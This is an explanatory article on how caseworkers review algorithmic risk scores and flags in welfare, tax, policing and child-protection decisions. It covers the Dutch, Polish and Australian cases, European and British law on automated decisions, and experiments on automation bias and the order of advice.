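# Caseworkers and human review in algorithmic public decisions

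## From algorithmic flag to official decision

Governments use software to help run welfare benefits, child protection, employment services and taxation. Some of these systems calculate a risk score, a number that ranks a case by the predicted chance of a stated outcome. Others raise a flag, a signal that a case needs attention, for instance because two income records don't match. Others make the decision automatically. Agencies often assure people that an official has the final say. Usually that official is a caseworker, a front-line employee who handles individual cases, such as a benefit officer, a job counsellor or a screener of child-maltreatment reports. The value of that assurance depends on how caseworkers use the software's output and whether they are able to depart from it.

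### One claim, from record to appeal

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes the Dutch child benefit process from birth certificate to decision. The municipality registers the child, and the record passes to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit. Software there prepares an application, which the parents check. In 2014, software also made the decision in 77% of cases. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the case was tagged for possible fraud or because it had an international element and the database lacked the necessary data.

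Suppose a claim carries the fraud tag. A caseworker opens it, looks at whatever the screen shows, perhaps asks the parents for documents, and grants or refuses the benefit. The parents receive a notice. Another public body also receives the result, and its computers begin preparing an application for a means-tested supplement, so a caseworker's mistake can affect that application too. Parents who disagree with the decision can object and then go to court. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) notes that Dutch law makes the objection stage mandatory.

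Most families never meet the caseworker. When a child turns 6 or 12, the software changes the amount. The parents get the underlying decision only if they ask for it, and it is hard to contest a decision without seeing it.

### Four arrangements

The official's power in such a chain depends on where the software's output sits.

An algorithm's output can serve as advice to a caseworker. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies a Dutch city, under a made-up name, where caseworkers consult a tool called Avola when they assess eligibility for welfare. Avola is a business rule engine, software that applies written legal rules to the facts of a case, and the caseworker still makes the decision. The risk score that child-protection screeners see in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is also mostly advice.

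The output can instead be a default decision, which stands unless an official overrides it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted each job seeker into one of three categories, which determined the level of support. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that counsellors had the authority to override the category. Officials can reject a default just as they can reject advice, but the two differ when the official does nothing. A caseworker who ignores advice still has to decide the case, whereas a counsellor who ignores a default has confirmed it, so she has to act only if she disagrees.

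In other agencies the output is a flag that opens an investigation. The Dutch tax authority receives about 11 million returns a year, and according to Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, software settles some 90% of them. A fixed set of fraud-risk rules selects the rest for review by a tax official. The official may have wide powers over the returns she receives, including the power to clear one that was wrongly flagged, but she can't catch a return that the rules should have flagged and didn't.

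Finally, some decisions are automated unless someone appeals. Dutch speeding fines have worked this way since 1990. A camera photographs the number plate, police clerks enter the data into a computer, and a central collection agency's system issues the fine. An official with power to judge the case sees it only if the driver appeals to the public prosecutor. Appeals are rare, and the official who hears one has less discretion than prosecutors had under the old system. Prosecutors could then reduce the fine if a driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law does not allow this.

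One agency can use several arrangements at once, as the Dutch tax authority does, and a system's official description does not establish which one is used in practice. Bovens and Zouridis write that by the early 1980s, the officials who awarded Dutch student grants were still formally responsible for every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. The EDPS describes a similar pattern in Durham's police force in England, where officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation but frequently followed an algorithm's risk category. It advises presuming that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations. For public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, list forms of oversight ranging from yes-or-no approval to interactive use of the system, but acknowledge that existing research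 gives no concrete answer about which form suits which setting.

### Where discretion went

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case. The classic account of it is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). No statute settles in advance whether a particular applicant is employable or a particular parent is unwilling to pay, so an official has to decide. Lipsky argued that the decisions and routines of such officials "effectively become the public policies they carry out". He also saw these officials as constrained. According to the book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, they are supposed to judge cases individually, but the structure of their jobs makes that impossible. Caseloads are huge, resources short and goals vague, so they develop routines for handling people in bulk. Caseworkers therefore needed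 shortcuts long before algorithms arrived, and a risk score gives them another.

Bovens and Zouridis trace the history of Dutch student grants over several decades and describe how officials used their discretion before computers. Officials knew most of their applicants. They telephoned students to ask how they were getting on, and they estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that he could pay for his own education.

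Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print decisions. But automating one step forces an agency to standardise the steps before it. Printed decisions need templates, templates need fixed categories of case, and those categories determine what information the agency needs to collect. Each round of automation left the official less to decide, until by the early 1980s only the button remained. A 1986 law then replaced the awarding officers with clerks who typed in forms. The software produced the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

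Bovens and Zouridis call an agency where staff handle cases through forms and decision trees on a screen a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that follows, citizens or other agencies supply the data directly, and staff maintain the systems and answer questions. Human involvement in individual cases falls from full in the original street-level bureaucracy to partial at the screen level and none at the system level. Discretion passes to the designers and lawyers who turn legislation into code, and their choices can also be wrong. An administrative court, for example, rejected the way the student-grant system had translated the rules on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis did not see the change as only a loss, since an automated decision isn't swayed by an official noticing through the window that an applicant has come by car.

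They limited the claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed law, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. A later literature review, *Digital discretion*, also concluded that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is shrinking. But Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens report a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar in which operational staff kept some freedom of choice, though the system concealed it. They add that officials in complex areas of law can still influence a result through the information they enter. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, likewise hold that public-sector algorithms often redistribute discretion. They reviewed the 409 systems in Canada's federal AI register and found that the register obscures the human discretion needed to run them, which makes a public list of systems a poor guide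 to how much power any caseworker has left.

### Nominal review

Human review is nominal when an official formally makes the decision but lacks the time, information, authority or inclination to change the outcome. European data-protection law uses a related test, which is whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful.

The Polish job centres had at least three of these problems together. According to the EDPS, counsellors had excessive workloads, too little training, and outputs in a form that made it hard to judge whether they fitted the person. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. The EDPS's example of missing inclination is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income and issued debt notices. Staff could in theory override the system, but management's targets rewarded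 the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. A lack of inclination need not be a personal failing, since an official who expects trouble if she overrules a score that later turns out to be right has a reason to accept it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arrive at a similar list by asking what a person needs to reduce a system's risks. Their "causal power" is roughly authority, "epistemic access" is information, and "fitting intentions" are inclination. They do not list time separately, but they add self-control, the ability to choose a course and carry it through, which includes staying attentive during a dull task.

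Each missing condition needs its own remedy. Training does not help a counsellor whose manager forbids overrides, and someone with no time to read the file cannot make good use of an override button. In *How Context Matters*, a study of the same Polish algorithm, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) criticises earlier research for concentrating on the cognitive limits of the person using the algorithm. She finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shape what front-line staff can oversee.

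Caseworkers do have cognitive limits, and three recur in the research. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban quote a definition of it as "overreliance on algorithmic advice even in the face of 'warning signals' from other sources". Selective adherence is following advice when it fits one's prior view of the person and discounting it when it does not. Confirmation bias is seeking or weighing evidence so that it supports what one already suspects.

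An algorithm might flag a claimant for undeclared earnings when a payslip in the file shows that the earnings belong to someone else with the same name. A caseworker with automation bias would raise the debt anyway. One who adheres selectively would read the payslip if she trusted the claimant but otherwise accept the flag. A caseworker with confirmation bias would go on to search the bank statements for more suspicious income and mistake a birthday present for wages. Officials can make all of these errors even with enough time and full authority. An unbiased official's review can still be purely nominal if her manager has banned overrides.

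### Why an agreement rate is not enough

The easiest figure for agencies to produce about human review is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the system's recommendation. Officials can agree with most recommendations without rubber-stamping them, and a few overrides are not proof that human review works as a safeguard.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 are wrong. Two reviewers each override 50. One reads the files and finds 40 of the errors, but also overturns 10 correct recommendations. The other overrides at random. Since 5% of the recommendations are wrong, she can expect to correct only about 2.5 errors.

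| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions at the end | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 95% |
| Overrides at random | 50 | about 2.5 | about 47.5 | about 95 | 95% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

The bottom row also shows the result with no reviewer. Compared with that, one reviewer removes more than half of the errors and the other nearly doubles them, even though both have an agreement rate of 95%.

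The arithmetic is general for yes-or-no decisions. Let *E* be the number of wrong recommendations, *O* the number of overrides and *C* the number of corrective overrides, those that replace a wrong recommendation with a right decision. Then *E* − *C* errors survive and *O* − *C* overrides create new ones, so

wrong decisions = *E* + *O* − 2*C*.

The agreement rate gives only *O*. If *E* and *O* are both 50, the final number of wrong decisions can be anywhere from 0 to 100. Similarly, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains that a given rate of following the system is compatible with a range of joint accuracy, which narrows as the rate approaches 100%. Even a rate of 100% does not show how carefully the reviewer checked the files, because someone who checked every file carefully would also agree every time if the system made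 no mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little, or are too confident in themselves, override accurate outputs. Agreement can also rise for poor reasons. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 online participants judge used-car prices with the help of a system that was right 75% of the time. When the display showed that the system's photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, participants followed its advice more, although the advice was no more likely to be correct in those cases. The participants were not officials deciding benefit claims, but an agency that saw only a similar rise in its agreement rate could not tell whether its decisions had improved.

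A caseworker who agrees with an algorithm's recommendation may have reached the same conclusion on her own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision already matches the advice, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only over cases where the human and machine recommendations differ. In an experiment, researchers can ask for a first judgement before showing the advice, but an agency that puts the score on the opening screen has no record of what the caseworker thought before seeing it.

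### Kinds of evidence

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. Sterz and colleagues call the results mixed and point to studies in which operators caught a system's errors. The question is hard to settle partly because different kinds of study measure different parts of the problem.

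Statutes and court rulings establish what a reviewer must be able to do but don't describe actual practice. Laboratory and survey experiments come closest to measuring *C*, because the researchers plant the errors and know where they are. These experiments can also vary one condition at a time, but their participants have no caseload or manager. Field trials give the score to real caseworkers and can show whether decisions change, though often not whether the changed decisions were right. Override records from a working agency provide *O*, sometimes with the official's stated reason.

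To learn *E* and *C* for real decisions, someone has to re-examine the cases, which is expensive and usually covers only those that somebody had a reason to select. Transcripts and interviews can show how a caseworker reasons about a score, including when she agrees with it. Workplace studies and public inquiries are the best sources on how much time she has, what targets she works to and what happens to staff who object. Inquiries can often compel documents and testimony that no researcher would obtain, but governments tend to set them up only after something has gone badly wrong.

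## What the law asks of a human reviewer

Some laws restrict decisions that software makes alone. Whether the restriction applies depends on whether a person took a real part in the particular case. Other laws allow the software but require its developer and the agency using it to arrange human oversight, so compliance depends on how the developer built the system and how the agency staffed it.

### Restrictions on solely automated decisions

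The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that are authorised by an EU or national law that lays down safeguards. Contract and consent rarely suit a welfare office, so an agency that wants software alone to refuse benefits generally needs a statute. The safeguards may include a right to human intervention, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

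An agency without such a statute has the easier option of putting an official at the end of the process. Ben Green, who surveyed 41 policy documents for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that any nominal human involvement satisfies the wording of these laws. Agencies therefore have a reason to add a reviewer who only rubber-stamps decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German company that produced them. SCHUFA calculated a score and a bank decided on the loan, so SCHUFA arguably decided nothing. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In passages that Law360 quotes in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges noted that a low score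 led to refusal "in almost all cases" and reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies circumvent Article 22 of the GDPR. The law firm Bristows adds, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, that the court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

A risk score that caseworkers nearly always follow looks a lot like SCHUFA's. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and a score that only selects a file for checking doesn't refuse anything. In April 2024 the Dutch government asked its data-protection authority for advice on tools that select tax returns and benefit applications for checking. The authority replied that October in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024).

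"Almost all cases" is in effect a measure of how often reviewers agree with the system, so it can't show whether anyone read the file. Green reports that guidance from European regulators also treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is solely automated. An agency could satisfy that guidance by regularly overriding the system, even if some of the overrides corrected no errors.

Regulators have tried to describe what a reviewer must be able to do. The EU's data-protection authorities wrote in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The Dutch authority went further with *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a set of practical tools based on guidelines, scientific literature, a few court decisions and its own staff's experience. The tools cover the reviewer, the design of the technology, the process and the agency's governance. According to Digital Policy Alert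 in *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final version requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not only the algorithm's inputs. In Britain, Chambers reports in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects reviewers to have the authority to change an outcome and to be able to influence it before it takes effect. A caseworker who first sees a case after the refusal letter has gone out may provide a remedy, but she took no part in the decision.

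Britain has since changed what follows when a decision is solely automated. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with new Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) dates the change to 5 February 2026. The new section, *Automated individual decision-making*, adopts the regulators' idea that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Most such decisions no longer need one of the old exceptions. Instead, the agency must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks for it and allow her to contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. The parallel rules for police, also headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018),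 cover legal effects only when they are adverse.

So if a reviewer only rubber-stamps a decision, an EU agency may have automated something it had no power to automate, whereas a British agency could often have automated the decision lawfully and is at fault for withholding the safeguards. The ICO was still consulting on the details in spring 2026, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

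### Duties to oversee the system

The EU's AI Act mainly uses the other technique. It classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires the developer to build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

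These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to benefit systems and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a benefits claimant in the EU can invoke Article 22 but not Articles 14 and 26.

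The AI Act may not cover some welfare software. Its recitals exclude programs that only execute rules written by people, and Avola, the Dutch rule engine for welfare eligibility, could be one of these. De Troya and colleagues report that the city using Avola nevertheless labels it high risk in its public register. Whether a person or a machine-learning model wrote the rule makes little difference to a claimant whom the software has wrongly assessed.

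Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, grades systems by their likely impact and sets the role of the official accordingly. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions with a high or very high impact require human intervention at specific points, and a human must make the final decision. Lower-impact decisions may be fully automated.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, an April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, directs federal agencies to provide suitable human oversight and training for high-impact AI, and to offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. But it doesn't govern the states' and counties' own systems, and states and counties make most of the country's decisions about welfare and child protection. State statutes are patchy. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a Colorado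 law that requires meaningful human review when agencies use facial recognition, and a Connecticut privacy law that lets consumers opt out of solely automated decisions. For most benefit claimants, the older guarantee of due process matters more. It generally entitles them to notice of a decision, an explanation, and a hearing before a human officer.

### What the rules take for granted

All of these rules assume that a caseworker can spot a wrong flag, has the time and authority to reject it, and does reject it.

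The rules cover authority best, since a statute can confer it, though the Polish job centres showed that a manager can take it away again. To help reviewers notice mistakes, Article 14 relies on good design and awareness of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, because studies Green cites found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. The rules cover time least, as Article 26 requires "support" but sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per file. None of the policies in Green's survey required an agency to test before launch whether its staff could work with the tool as intended.

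### Green's case against oversight policies

Green argues that this untested assumption is false and harmful. He says people struggle to judge an algorithm's output and usually override it in the wrong cases. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if more than half of the overrides correct a mistake, as the formula *E* + *O* − 2*C* implies. He reads the evidence, much of it from laboratory experiments, as showing that people typically fall short of this. American judges, for instance, often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them, and decided harshly more often when the defendant was Black. Green also thinks the task is unreasonable, since an agency buys a system because it predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to find the system's mistakes.

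A promise of human oversight does harm by reassuring people, which makes a flawed tool easier to adopt, and by giving the tool's sponsors somebody to blame. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that the detective had been disciplined, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts re-arrest, at sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing.

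He proposes a two-stage alternative that puts the burden of proof on the agency at both stages. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the reviewers.

In the first stage, the agency justifies the tool in writing. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency has to show how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is poor. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is good, the agency can mostly automate it, and too much human involvement may make the decisions worse. In mixed cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them. The agency must also present evidence that its form of oversight works, from experiments with laypeople first and then with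 practitioners, and it must keep monitoring after launch.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the tool without approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

The factual claim is the more vulnerable part of Green's argument. He mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County in which child-protection staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, so the quality of review may depend on the office and the task. His demand for evidence still holds, because if some offices review well and others badly, a regulator can't tell which is which without testing them. The approval stage is harder to defend. He admits that robust public participation remains an open challenge, and a council that can't judge a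 technical report may become another rubber stamp.

### A hearing, reasons and someone to blame

Green's evidence is mostly about accuracy, and there are other reasons to want an official. Suppose a mother misses an appointment because her child is in hospital. The benefit system's software records attendance but not the reasons for absence, so it cuts her payment. If a named official is responsible for the decision, the mother can tell that official what happened, and the official can restore the payment and be required to give reasons. The official doesn't need to be good at spotting errors in a file, because the mother points out the error. This is roughly what due process is for, and Green accepts that ethical and contextual judgements about individuals need a human.

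This is a good argument for guaranteeing a hearing, but a hearing can also be a formality. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that notices are often vague or contradictory, claimants often lack a lawyer, and hearing officers often defer to the algorithm. Some officers have little else to go on because the algorithm has replaced the other criteria. An official who can't find out why a score is high can't explain it to the mother. Green adds that a right to later review puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed. A hearing is still worth having, but it doesn't justify using a faulty tool, even if a caseworker approves the output first.

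Naming an official as the reviewer also gives an agency someone convenient to blame for a missed error. The EDPS warns against this in its September 2025 paper and recommends that the agency examine its alerts, procedures and design before it blames the reviewer.

### Measuring the reviewers

The EDPS paper disclaims any legal interpretation, but its definition of "meaningful" oversight is more demanding than the regulators' criteria because it requires the reviewer's involvement to improve the quality of decisions. A caseworker with full authority who considered every relevant factor would still fail this test if she overturned more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

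An agency can apply the test only if it measures what its reviewers do. The EDPS recommends regular external audits and suggests having officials record their own judgement before they see the system's. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. The EDPS treats that figure as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of rubber-stamping. A more revealing method comes from security screening, where software inserts fictitious threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and shows the operator whether she caught them. A benefit agency could similarly plant false flags among its test cases and count how many its reviewers correctly overrode, because it would know where the errors were.

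Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, are more hopeful about human oversight than Green. They state that it improves outcomes and cite his article in support, even though it argues the opposite. Their later discussion of the limits of oversight is closer to his. They mostly add recommendations for the agency around the caseworker. If an algorithm regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need, they say, someone with more authority should fix it so that front-line staff don't have to correct it case by case. Managers should also investigate if the override rate suddenly drops, and state whether an official may replace the system's result or only adjust it within a margin.

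They also address the gap in the statutes about time. They say staff numbers should rise with the number of algorithmic decisions, even though this reduces the savings that made the system attractive. If an agency can't review cases promptly, they suggest that it consider presuming in the claimant's favour, so that the agency rather than the claimant bears the consequences of having too few reviewers.

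## Laboratory and survey experiments on how officials use algorithmic advice

Experimenters can test what makes people follow an algorithm's advice by changing, for example, the ethnic background of the person in the case file or when the advice appears. But most participants have never handled a benefit claim, and their choices can't cause anyone to lose money or custody of a child.

### Advice that fits what people already think

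In an office it is hard to tell automation bias from selective adherence, because a caseworker who accepts a wrong flag may have trusted the software or distrusted the claimant. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, credit Alon-Barkat and Busuioc with a first experimental test of the problem. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave Dutch participants a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, whereas automation bias would have led them to follow it more.

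A second study repeated this and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. A third study, with Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the result would also fit if civil servants had always differed from the public in this respect.

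The comparison with a human expert also shows only whether participants accept wrong predictions more often from an algorithm. If they accept them equally often from both, the experiment records no automation bias, although the teacher still gets an unfair assessment.

Selten and his co-authors sent a survey to about 400 serving Dutch police officers and analysed the answers of 124, who completed 294 scenarios between them. Each scenario described a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing, and the officer had to choose one of two places from which to help fence off the area. The researchers knew from interviews which place would look right to an officer. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers nearly always flee in fast cars. A mock system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended either the place that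 would look right or the other one at random, with or without a short explanation.

Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted advice more when it matched their professional judgement. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged about 5.3 for matching advice and 4.9 for conflicting advice, a difference of 0.38 points. Both averages are above the middle of the scale, so the result is milder than the researchers' conclusion that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought. Each extra point of trust was associated with roughly 28% higher odds of following a recommendation, although the confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 60%. Even if trust caused all of that increase, a 0.38-point gap would raise the odds by only about 10%.

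The article also suggests that officers' independence could guard against faulty recommendations. But the researchers sorted the places by whether they fitted officers' judgement, not by whether they were correct, so the experiment can't show whether officers who overrode a recommendation were correcting an error or being stubborn.

Race had a similar influence in an experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) summarise in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and they followed the algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

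### Letting people change the advice

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether a reviewer improves the result. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each student, participants saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject, and chose to get a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers picked almost identical recommendations and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

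Participants who could not adjust the algorithm's recommendations chose to use it 66% of the time. Allowing adjustments raised this share by 7 percentage points and made participants more confident in their predictions. However, their predictions were slightly less accurate, missing the true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not make adjustments.

A loss of 0.6 percentiles is small, but the pattern of corrections is more worrying. The reviewers changed 63% of the recommendations, but they changed the worst ones less often than the others (60% against 64%) and made smaller changes when they did. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an emergency brake.

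It would have been hard for the participants to do so because they had no information that the model lacked, and its recommendation was far off only when a student's result differed from what the profile suggested. Their position resembles that of a benefit officer who sees only a score and the database fields behind it. An officer who can telephone the claimant or open a payslip has a better chance of finding the error. The result on uptake gives some support to Green's warning that people are more willing to adopt an algorithm when they are promised oversight, though the participants were students choosing advice for themselves, not officials buying a system for an agency.

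The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen had performed.

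About a third of the professionals decided without algorithmic advice. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" system that used neither. The researchers told those who saw recommendations which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

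The professionals followed both systems at the same low rate. Even when a system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

The systems' influence was weak, but it still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Users of the fair system showed no such preference, and users of the generic system discriminated against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

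Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination, and a summary by EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that it may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. Testing the second requires comparing people's final choices with what the system would have decided alone. People followed the generic system so rarely that they must have rejected many of its biased recommendations, so their choices were probably less biased than the system's. A woman applying for a loan would still have done better with a professional who had never seen the advice.

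### Judging before seeing the advice

The EDPS suggests that officials record their own judgement before they see the system's. Agudo and her co-authors tested this order with 150 lay participants from Spain, who rated the probability of guilt in three criminal cases as high, medium or low. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, though two were ambiguous. A fictitious AI system also rated the probability of guilt, as either high or low. Its rating agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the system's rating and half gave it afterwards.

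| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, wrong advice | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer when confirming or changing the wrong advice | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own judgement, correct advice (right in both cases) | 35.1% | 63.2% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong advice judged the case much better than those who had. Once they saw it, many abandoned a correct answer, and the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Recording a judgement first seems to do less to protect the decision than to show the agency when an official changed her mind. The bottom row shows that correct advice helped the people who saw it early.

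Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the system's wrong rating. Agudo and colleagues rightly treat this as low compliance, but only 58 participants gave the right answer. The other 67 must have chosen "medium". An agency that compared its officials' decisions with the system's would count all 67 as overrides, although none of them corrected the error.

In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated the probability of guilt in nine cases, three of them with wrong advice, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the system to guilt, participants who judged before seeing the advice gave an average rating of 18, and those who saw the advice first gave an average of 28. Although the researchers had deliberately made the evidence easy to judge, the wrong advice still shifted participants' judgement, but not enough to reverse it.

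Green and Chen got a more encouraging result in another experiment, in which participants estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar effect when people judged the carbohydrates in a meal. People who decided first followed wrong advice less, though they still sometimes followed it. The order therefore matters, but an agency shouldn't rely on it as a substitute for a second piece of evidence.

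### Explanations and accountability

Explanations of algorithmic advice have helped less than their advocates hoped. In the police experiment they had no significant effect on trust, whether or not the advice matched the officers' judgement. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system, with retired police officers and lay people as users. The combined form raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve decisions, and no form helped users to trust the system appropriately. Officials who trust a tool more but are no better at judging it may accept more of its mistakes.

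The content of an explanation matters, though. In the robbery scenario, officers were told that the place near the motorway was recommended because robbers often flee that way, which they already knew. A benefit officer would learn more from an explanation that named the two income records behind a flag, because she could then check whether they belonged to the same person. The police experiment did not test explanations of that kind.

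Being answerable for the result may help more. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop (2020)* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and other research suggesting that time pressure may increase reliance on the system. But it matters whom the official answers to. Gaudeul and her co-authors interviewed 13 of their professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. If an employer rewards staff for agreeing with the system, making them more accountable could lead them to agree with it more often.

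### Why the results conflict

Automation bias is well documented in medicine and aviation. Agudo and her co-authors cite a study of prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. The experiments on public decisions mostly found weaker deference to algorithmic advice, or none.

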